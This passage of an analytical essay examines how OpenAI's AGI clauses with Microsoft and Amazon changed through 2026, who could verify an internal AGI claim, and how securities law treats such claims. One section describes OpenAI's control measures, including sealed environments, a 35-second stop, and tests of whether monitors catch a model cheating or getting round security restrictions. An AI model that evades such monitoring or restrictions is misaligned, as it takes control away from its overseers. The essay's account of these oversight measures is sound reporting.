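Research IP (intellectual property) meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft was also to keep its exclusive rights "until" AGI, and Azure was to remain the only cloud through which developers could reach OpenAI's models for the same period. The summary doesn't specify whether declaring AGI was enough or whether the declaration had to be verified.

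The licence for post-AGI models was the largest change. The 2019 clause was meant to keep AGI from Microsoft. From October 2025, Microsoft had the right to use AGI for years, subject to unspecified "safety guardrails", and the clause mainly concerned money and research methods. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

Nobody outside the companies knows what definition the panel was supposed to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies hadn't named the panel's members, its criteria or a definition, and that Altman and Nadella had shown in a joint podcast that they didn't share one. Siegler thought the panel was an improvement on OpenAI's board, which he said had "a huge conflict of interest", but he doubted that experts could define something the companies couldn't.

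The profit test could hardly have survived the restructuring in its reported form. OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no maximum, so "the maximum total profits" owed to early investors could no longer be calculated. The companies might have kept $100 billion as a fixed number, returned to the 2019 wording or written something new.

### 2026: from "unchanged" to gone

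On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding from a group that included Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said their own terms stayed the same, and described the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether a system met it as "unchanged" (OpenAI, 2026). So the contract still contained a definition, which the companies again didn't publish.

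Two months later, on 27 April, they announced an amended agreement. The terms that OpenAI (2026) listed, and that Microsoft published in the same words, include these:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, at the same percentage but up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but other companies can now have one too.
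- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI.
- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so journalists and analysts inferred that the AGI clause had ended from the phrase about technology progress. Willison wrote that it had ended "as far as I can tell", while Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported this as fact. Field stated the same conclusion in The Verge's headline, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

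They are very probably right. A declaration can't stop payments that have a fixed end date and a fixed cap, and Brockman said in September that the term no longer had a contractual trigger. But the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" applies only to the payments, and the announcement doesn't mention research IP or the panel.

In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, Malik (2026) reported in July that the companies had revised their partnership again. He describes the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, which the companies had already announced in April, so his report probably doesn't refer to a further amendment.

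### Why both companies might have wanted it gone

The clause originally protected OpenAI's mission and later gave the company bargaining power. Its value depended on Microsoft believing that OpenAI might use it, but that belief also made OpenAI a riskier investment. Particle News, summarising reports from late 2024, said OpenAI wanted to renegotiate partly because the clause might deter Microsoft from investing more. Other investors could have hoped for an early declaration, since it would have ended OpenAI's payments. OpenAI's future costs therefore depended on a judgment that nobody could predict, which is awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

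Under the October agreement, a verified AGI declaration at the end of 2026 would have stopped OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. The published terms don't give the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays, but at $50 billion of revenue a year, every ten percentage points are worth $5 billion a year. Continuing the payments through 2030 therefore costs OpenAI roughly $20 billion for every ten points, assuming no growth and before applying the cap, whose size is also unpublished.

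In April, OpenAI gave up its chance of that saving in return for an end date and a limit on its payments. Under the October terms, the payments had no stated end except AGI, so OpenAI might have kept paying well beyond 2030 if the panel had kept refusing to confirm AGI. OpenAI also got permission to sell through other clouds, which seems to have been more urgent. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the talks began because OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft thought this might breach the existing contract.

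Microsoft gave up exclusivity and accepted the cap, but a panel could no longer cut off its income. It could also keep the share it used to pay OpenAI, which The Decoder puts at 20 percent of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. Foley quotes two analysts at the research firm Directions on Microsoft. Wes Miller thought the deal would help distract regulators worried about customers being locked in to Microsoft, and David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI while working more with Anthropic.

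Hood's prediction from 2019 may matter more than any of this. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026). That is more than the roughly $13 billion it had invested in OpenAI in total, although the $24.1 billion is revenue, not profit, and includes the revenue share as well as cloud services. Foley reports that OpenAI also accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. A supplier with that much business on order wants its customer to be able to raise money and pay its bills, and a fight over whether a model was AGI would not have helped OpenAI do either.

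Neither chief executive seemed attached to the term. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, The Decoder reports, two months before he signed a contract that depended on it. Nadella had already dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking", in the words of The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10 percent.

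### The same declaration on two dates

If OpenAI had declared on 31 December 2025 that an internal system was AGI, the declaration alone would have changed little, because the October agreement was in force. OpenAI would have kept paying Microsoft while the panel considered the declaration, and the companies published no deadline for the panel's decision.

One term did depend on the declaration itself. Until OpenAI declared AGI, Microsoft had to stay under certain limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's IP to develop its own AGI. Read literally, the term would have lifted those limits once OpenAI made the declaration, even if the panel later found that OpenAI was wrong. OpenAI would therefore have risked freeing a competitor from those limits before it gained anything itself.

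If the panel had then rejected the claim, the payments would have continued and Microsoft would have kept its research rights through 2030. If the panel had confirmed it, both would have ended. OpenAI might still have owed some money, because the October terms spread the payments over a longer period and the summary doesn't cover amounts already due.

Microsoft would probably also have lost its rights to the system the panel had just examined. OpenAI's summary lists "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, and Microsoft's rights to research IP were to end with verification. This isn't certain, because the summary's next sentence excludes model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from research IP. But that sentence opens with "Beyond that", which suggests that internal models were an exception to the exclusion. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the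 deal, also found the division between research and other IP unclear.

On this reading, if OpenAI had released an AGI, Microsoft would have had a licence to it through 2032. If OpenAI had kept the AGI internal and used it to design better products, Microsoft would have had rights to the products but not to the AGI itself. The agreement therefore gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI before releasing it, and perhaps to delay the release.

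If OpenAI makes the same declaration on 31 December 2026, the April terms apply, and they don't mention a panel. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030 or until the payments reach the cap. Microsoft keeps its licence, which is no longer exclusive, through 2032. It also keeps its shares.

Research IP is the one possible exception. Microsoft's research rights may have ended in April, or they may now run through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves. The October rule could also have survived, since an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change. If it did, a verified declaration would still end those rights. Brockman's remark in September suggests that the rule did not survive, though he was answering a reporter's question and not interpreting the contract.

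Even if an AGI declaration triggers nothing in the contract, Microsoft may have no access to an internal system on that date. The licence described in April covers "models and products". If the companies still treat internal models as research IP and the research rights have already ended, Microsoft would have to wait until OpenAI released the system.

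## Who could decide that an internal system is AGI

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft specified who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. At first this was the nonprofit's board, and later an expert panel had part of the role. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have that role now. If Altman's forecast comes true, outsiders also won't be able to try the system themselves.

### What "internal" covers

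An internal system could be a model still in training, a model that only researchers use, or one that employees across the company use in their daily work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines the first two in a research stage, which is followed by internal deployment to staff and then external deployment to customers. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains the rules for each stage.

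During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models in closed-off environments without internet access and monitors everything they produce. A central control system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI relies on isolation at this stage because it doesn't think alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) can prevent harm by itself yet.

Before staff can use a model outside that environment, it has to pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI tests it for failures such as getting round security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it tends to behave. The company also tests how easily its monitors could catch the model misbehaving, which is easier if, for instance, the model writes out its intention to cheat. Once staff have the model, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's Slack messages and its source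 code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. The model goes through another review before release to customers, which for the most capable models includes tests by outsiders.

Training and use by researchers belong to the same stage, so no such review separates them. The closest thing is a principle in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI was still turning this principle into a framework, and described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as a goal.

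None of these reviews tests whether a model is AGI, so a model could pass easily and be nowhere near AGI, or be AGI and fail. But the stage a model has reached affects how much anyone knows about it. If researchers have used a model only for mathematics in a sealed environment, even OpenAI would be partly guessing about how well it does office work. OpenAI would have some evidence after its accountants, lawyers and recruiters had used the model for three months.

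### From a forecast to a verified finding

"Deciding" that a system is AGI can also mean several things: a forecast, a personal opinion, a formal declaration by the company, or a verified finding. A verified finding requires someone other than OpenAI to check a declaration and conclude that it is correct.

| Statement in August or September 2026 | Speaker | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year | Altman | Forecast |
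| Astra will invent new things, "a very AGI-like thing" | Altman | Forecast, though not that Astra would be AGI |
| "I think we're there" | Brockman | Personal opinion |
| "AGI has arrived" | Huang | Personal opinion |
| Astra has reached the "critical" level | OpenAI | Declaration about cybersecurity |
| An internal model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Declaration about mathematics |

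OpenAI made formal statements only about matters narrower than AGI. In his Stratechery interview, Brockman said he expected the company to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, but he wasn't sure which. At the launch, he also left users to judge whether Astra was AGI.

Both remarks leave the judgment to the public. That is reasonable for Astra, which people can try on their own work, but it doesn't work for a system that only OpenAI's staff can use.

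### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI has already made public claims about an unreleased system. On 8 September it announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The model proved that this can happen, even when the outside force acting on the fluid is smooth.

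OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone else had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes solutions always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They also passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. When a further-trained version became available, they switched the agents to it.

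The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, and the proof was ready 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Outsiders could check the result because OpenAI published both the proof and the Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people must still confirm that the statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the original question. They could compare it with the official description that Charles Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote for the Clay Institute, and OpenAI specified which of its lettered statements the proof established. Although one OpenAI model prepared the check of another's work, nobody has to trust Astra or OpenAI about whether the steps are valid, because Lean's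 checker verifies them.

They do have to trust OpenAI for almost everything else about the model. The announcement mentions "unprecedented performance in our benchmarks" but gives no scores and no results on ordinary work. The figures for the number of agents, the hours and the amount of human steering also come from OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, which few employers would spend on a task.

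Outsiders couldn't establish how much the model had drawn on other people's work, either. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, according to a statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treated the dispute as a question of trust, because researchers need to know whether they can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries.

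For the Charter definition, the proof is excellent evidence about one kind of work. It may be reasonable to call the system highly autonomous, since choosing a problem and moving staff between teams is what a research director does. But no program can check most work, such as hiring or advising clients, the way Lean checks a proof. To find out whether the model outperforms people at such work, outsiders would have to test it, and they would first have to ask which version to test, because the researchers replaced the model during a single project.

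### Altman, his colleagues and the boards

Altman and Brockman can see any result the company has and can give their opinions whenever they like. OpenAI has published no rule on who may declare AGI in its name, although a statement from the chief executive on the company's website would be hard to read as anything but a company declaration. Both men have a strong but mixed interest in the answer, because a claim of AGI would attract investors and recruits before a possible public offering but would also attract regulators.

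OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a procedure for handling dangerous capabilities. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI could use the same procedure for AGI if it had a definition precise enough to apply.

The Foundation's board could probably still use its power over the company's directors to insist on making the AGI decision. It can ask for any test, but it depends on the company's staff to run it and report the results honestly. In November 2023 the board said it fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with it.

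The Foundation is supposed to put the mission first, but it also owns a large number of shares in the company, whose value would rise on good news. When the restructuring took effect in 2025, nearly all the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, so a second opinion from the other board would provide little independent judgment.

### Outside panels, governments and evaluators

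OpenAI could still appoint a panel of experts, even though no contract seems to require one. OpenAI would decide how much access and authority the panel had. Under the old arrangement, Microsoft stood to lose money if the panel said yes, so it had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's case. A voluntary panel would lack that advantage, but OpenAI could partly make up for it by letting a critic such as Gary Marcus choose some of the members.

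Government testers have no shares to protect, but they have little authority over an internal system. In the United States, an executive order from June lets developers give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The Next Web reports that the order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval in advance, and that the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models it covers. Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that officials had reviewed Astra. He said the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so the public might never learn what the testers found.

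The American review is also tied to a planned release, so a model that OpenAI meant to keep internal might never be reviewed. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, and it can demand access to them, including their source code. But The Next Web reports that this power applies only once a model is on the market. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. Such institutions would presumably test for danger first, and a model can be very dangerous without meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work such as bookkeeping.

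Governments also have a stake in the answer. An administration might like to announce that an American company had reached AGI first, while its security agencies might prefer no announcement.

Independent evaluators now have better access to OpenAI than any other outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules for disclosing conflicts of interest, settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. METR and Redwood Research had already published their own report on the July break-in at Hugging Face.

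An evaluator's verdict has no legal force, and a group that wants continued access has some reason to soften its criticism. Comparing OpenAI's models with nurses or accountants also isn't the job of these four evaluators. Groups that do make such comparisons, including the Center for AI Safety and Artificial Analysis, publish results for models that OpenAI and its rivals have released or are about to release. The simplest way to get an independent view of an internal system would be to give one of those groups the access that the embedded assessors already have.

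### The courts and GPT-4

A court could force OpenAI to produce evidence and then issue a binding ruling on whether a system is AGI. In his first suit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court in February 2024, Musk sought a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

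Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI. He argued that people still did vastly more of the economy's work than GPT-4 did, and that an AGI would be able to find new solutions to longstanding problems. By September 2026 OpenAI had a model that could find such solutions, but nobody outside the company knew how much of the economy's work it could do.

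Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. At trial in spring 2026, the jury heard claims that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether GPT-4, or any later model, was AGI.

Judges settle such questions only when someone's legal rights depend on the answer. The Microsoft licence was the obvious example, but the companies have apparently removed its AGI clause. A judge would have no stake in the outcome, but would have to interpret the Charter's phrase while paid experts argued for the reading that suited their side. Litigation is also slow. More than two years passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times.

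### Prediction markets

Prediction markets have to reach an answer so that they can pay out bets. Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by a certain date. Tying the contract to an announcement avoids the problem of defining AGI, but the contract would pay out on a premature announcement and would not pay out if OpenAI reached AGI without announcing it. Brockman's remarks show how this rule could still lead to a dispute, because whoever settles the contract would have to decide whether "I think we're there" counts as an announcement by OpenAI.

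Metaculus, a forecasting site where people stake their reputations rather than money, has a long-running question with its own test of general AI. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a scale model of a 1970s Ferrari. Because all four parts are required, a system that outperformed humans at every desk job would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model car.

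A prediction market's rules bind only its participants, and only for settling the question. Traders have no special access to an internal system, except any who work at OpenAI, who shouldn't be trading. They have a good reason to be accurate, but they are trying to predict how the site will apply its rule. If a one-dollar contract on an announcement trades at 30 cents, traders put the chance of an announcement at roughly 30 percent, which may be quite different from the chance that OpenAI has AGI.

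### Should OpenAI be the judge?

OpenAI could argue that it should decide whether an internal system is AGI because it wrote the definition, it alone has full access to the system, and nobody else has to accept its decision.

Writing a standard doesn't usually entitle people to judge their own work by it. The Clay Institute set the Navier–Stokes problem, but it didn't submit the solution, and it had fixed the wording 26 years before one arrived. OpenAI's best argument for judging its own system is that the Charter states the company's mission, so only OpenAI can say what it meant by "most" or "humans". That is a fair reason for OpenAI to choose the interpretation, which it could publish at any time. Someone must then measure whether the system meets it, and having written the Charter doesn't make OpenAI better at doing so.

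OpenAI can share access to the model, and has begun to do so with the embedded assessors. Access to the model isn't enough, because the definition compares the model with people, and OpenAI has no special access to the country's nurses and builders. OpenAI could reply that outsiders with a few weeks on site can't learn as much as staff who use the system every day. By the time the outsiders publish, their findings may also describe a version that OpenAI no longer uses.

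This reply shows that outsiders would need help from OpenAI's staff. But a company full of AI researchers is a poor sample of the economy, and people who have spent years building a system may notice its successes more than its failures. Their experience is a reason for outside judges to interview them, which the rules for embedded assessments already allow.

Nobody has to accept OpenAI's verdict, but many people would act on it. OpenAI's view of what counts as AGI could even affect a rival, because OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with certain projects that come close to building AGI first. OpenAI could answer that companies often announce their own milestones and that anyone who disagrees can say so.

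That answer justifies letting OpenAI declare AGI, and it would be odd to forbid a company to use the word. But the answer gives others no reason to believe the declaration. Although people who doubted Brockman about Astra could try Astra, OpenAI would hold nearly all the evidence about an internal system. OpenAI may be the right body to make a declaration, but someone else should verify it.

### What a credible verification would need

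The testers would first need a fixed interpretation of the Charter definition that settles the open choices about work, weights, human comparators, cost and supervision. OpenAI would have to publish it before testing began, so that critics could object before anyone knew the result.

Outsiders should draw the sample of tasks, and OpenAI shouldn't see the tasks in advance, since it could train the system on similar ones. If the testers draw tasks in proportion to the pay attached to them, every task counts equally, and the percentage the system wins estimates the share of all work at which it outperforms humans. With 400 tasks, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a system would have to win about 55 percent to show that it outperforms humans at more than half of the work. The margin would be wider if the tasks were clustered in a few occupations, because a system that is good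 at one legal task is probably good at another.

The comparison also needs more than one professional per task, since any one person might be unusually good or having a bad day. If three professionals did each task and three others graded the results without knowing who produced them, the work would take about 10,000 skilled hours at the speeds Patwardhan and colleagues measured for GDPval (404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one). At an assumed but plausible rate of $100 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. OpenAI spent more than that on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, if Bubeck's estimate is right.

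Testing physical tasks or work that takes months would cost much more. A sample of one-day tasks also can't show whether a system can hold down a job. To find out, testers could place it in a few dozen ordinary workplaces for three months, alongside new hires with the same duties, and then ask the managers which they would keep. That is longer than the 30 days allowed for the American government's reviews.

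The testers would need access to one fixed version of the system, and the same software and budget that OpenAI's own staff use. They would also need complete logs to see how often someone at OpenAI stepped in to help. Secrecy would make this harder, because OpenAI would want to protect its model and the testers would want to protect their tasks. In August, according to Latent Space, Google DeepMind announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluations, which run in a secure environment that reveals neither the test questions nor the model's weights. OpenAI and its testers could use a similar arrangement for most desk work, though not for the trial in real workplaces.

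Finally, the testers would have to be free to publish any result. The report should include the version tested, the cost, the human help and the failures, with examples. OpenAI could ask them to hold back details that would help an attacker, and could publish a reply, but it couldn't veto the report. If the system won 52 percent of the 400 tasks, the testers would have to report that they couldn't tell whether it was AGI.

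## What a declaration could change for investors, partners and customers

Even an unverified declaration could affect payments or investment if a contract depended on it or investors believed it. After the Microsoft clause was gone, the contract most likely to depend on AGI was Amazon's promise to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

### Amazon's $50 billion

In February 2026, while Amazon and OpenAI were still negotiating, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion first and that the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. The report relied on three people involved in the deal. Reuters said in a story published in The Standard that it could not immediately verify the report.

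The companies signed on 27 February. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file after major events, sets out the terms of the $35 billion investment. Amazon could buy the shares whenever it chose, but it had to buy any remaining ones once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

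GeekWire reviewed the longer agreement attached to the notice. Under that agreement, Amazon has five business days to pay after a "Mandatory Funding Event", the term for the milestone trigger. The public copy omits the definition of that event, the conditions OpenAI had to satisfy before Amazon bought more shares, and the events that could cancel the commitment. One of those cancelling events is known, because the $35 billion depended on a separate, unpublished agreement to develop products together.

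On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." He was ruling out terms like those in the Microsoft contract, under which OpenAI's payments would have stopped at AGI. GeekWire took his remark as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause, but under the terms The Information described, reaching AGI could have triggered Amazon's payment. The filing is consistent with the hidden milestone being AGI or something else, and Altman's statement could be true in either case.

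If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had a strong reason to declare it in the spring, because a valid declaration would have brought in up to $35 billion within about a week. Amazon is unlikely to have risked that much on the Charter's wording alone, so the redacted passage may contain the most exact definition of AGI that OpenAI has signed, if it mentions AGI at all.

A declaration can no longer trigger this payment, because Amazon has already made it. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* cites a 31 July filing showing that Amazon invested $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon didn't explain why it had paid the final $21.3 billion.

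Amazon paid in instalments, whereas a Mandatory Funding Event would have forced it to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the $13.7 billion was probably voluntary. The planned listing doesn't easily explain the final payment either. The money wasn't due until at least five business days after OpenAI published its registration statement, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, and OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft.

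张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese retelling of a Financial Times report, says Amazon agreed to pay its $50 billion investment in full although neither trigger for payment, a listing or a major AI breakthrough, had occurred. Amazon agreed only after OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered suing over the Amazon deal, so Amazon seems to have been waiting for a legal obstacle to go away rather than for AGI.

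Amazon now owns about 5 percent of OpenAI. If OpenAI lists, Amazon's shares will become ordinary shares, and Amazon expects not to be able to sell them for a customary period afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese summary of Amazon's quarterly report. Neither term depends on AGI. Amazon does not appear to have disclosed what the milestone was.

### Suppliers and customers

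SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest $30 billion in the same funding round. The Information reported that they would pay in three instalments over the year and mentioned no AGI condition for either.

Amazon announced that OpenAI would expand an existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years and use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. The contract isn't public, but Altman told CNBC that OpenAI no longer made the kind of deal that a promise to buy computing only until AGI would be. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's released products continues through 2032 whether or not anyone declares AGI.

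Customers couldn't use an internal system, so a declaration about it would give them nothing new and might even lead them to delay buying. The computer maker Osborne is often said to have ruined itself in 1983 by talking about its next machine before it could ship it, which led people to stop ordering the current one. OpenAI faces less of this risk because many customers pay by the month or by usage and can switch models when a better one comes out. A company about to sign a three-year contract would have more reason to wait, or at least to ask whether the price included the new system.

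Amazon could benefit if OpenAI then released the system through Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. Under the February agreement, Amazon is the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier.

### The end of the profit cap

How OpenAI divides its profits matters more to investors than whether it uses the word AGI. In 2019, OpenAI capped investors' returns, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later rounds. It advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

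The caps on investors' returns were meant for extreme success. Investors might never reach them if OpenAI became an ordinary profitable company, and the nonprofit would then get little. But if AGI made OpenAI richer than any company in history, nearly all the money above the caps would go to the nonprofit, to be used for everyone's benefit.

When ordinary shares replaced the capped returns in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares, which takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant partly restores the idea behind the caps, because the Foundation's portion grows if OpenAI does extraordinarily well.

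Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out $10 trillion. Take the early investors' caps as $100 billion and the employees' target as $150 billion, and ignore later investors. Under the old arrangement the nonprofit would have received $9.75 trillion. With 26 percent of the shares it would receive $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant added. Microsoft would have received at most $92 billion under the old arrangement, but a 27 percent holding would bring it $2.7 trillion, almost 30 times as much.

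This somewhat overstates the difference. New share sales have since diluted both holdings. Microsoft's largest cap, growing at 20 percent a year, would have risen from $60 billion to about $370 billion after ten years. A cap that grows this fast protects the nonprofit much less if AGI takes decades to pay off.

OpenAI argued in December 2024 that it needed more money than investors would provide without getting conventional shares. If that was true, the nonprofit may be better off with a quarter of a company that can afford to build AGI than with nearly all the excess profits of one that can't. But the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the largest gains, which were the reason for the cap.

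Neither arrangement required anyone to declare AGI, because the caps depended on money paid out, whatever OpenAI called its systems. Removing the caps in October 2025 did make talk of AGI more useful for selling shares. Under the caps, an investor who expected to reach the limit gained nothing from the possibility that OpenAI would earn ten times more, but now every investor has a share in those extra profits.

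### Where the share sale stands

OpenAI confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, can review such a draft before investors see it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the draft since, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI defines AGI in it, or whether the company presents AGI as an achievement, a goal or a risk.

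The expected date of OpenAI's IPO has moved several times. By late June, Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, even if that meant waiting until 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, and that OpenAI's losses were widening. Most recently, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

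Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026 on 11 September, eight days after Astra's release. In an interview described in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), he said that safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that this was the reason for its complicated structure.

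That remark matters to investors considering an internal AGI because OpenAI might decide not to sell the most valuable system it had ever built, or might sell it late and with heavy restrictions. A declaration could therefore lead investors to raise their estimate of what OpenAI can do but expect it to take longer to earn money from the system.

### How securities law would treat a claim of AGI

American law already restricts what OpenAI can tell investors. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids material misstatements in connection with the sale of any security, including shares in private companies. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of breaking this rule.

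A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. AGI could easily be material even if it were unlikely. A one in ten chance of a system that doubled the value of a $1 trillion company would be worth $100 billion.

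Courts often dismiss claims over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

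A 1995 law protects many company forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Amazon's announcement of the OpenAI deal ended with a long notice of this kind. But the law doesn't cover IPOs or companies that don't yet file regular public reports, so OpenAI would have to rely on a weaker principle that courts developed, under which specific warnings can make a forecast less misleading.

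The table applies these rules to statements about AGI. The last statement is invented.

| Statement | Kind | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Slogan | Too vague to support a claim |
| "I do think we're there" | Opinion | Safe if sincere and OpenAI isn't hiding evidence against it |
| OpenAI will have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Forecast | Safer with specific warnings, riskier if staff already knew it was unrealistic |
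| "Our system does 60 percent of American work, by pay, better than people" | Fact | Misleading if the tests don't support it |

Exaggerating how much an AI system does without human help has already led to charges. In 2025 American authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers overseas were completing them by hand. OpenAI could get into similar trouble if it called a system "highly autonomous" while its own staff kept correcting the system's work.

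The rules therefore give OpenAI a reason to be vague. If it named the occupations, the people its AI was compared with and the pass mark, investors would learn much more from a declaration, but they could also sue much more easily if the declaration proved wrong.

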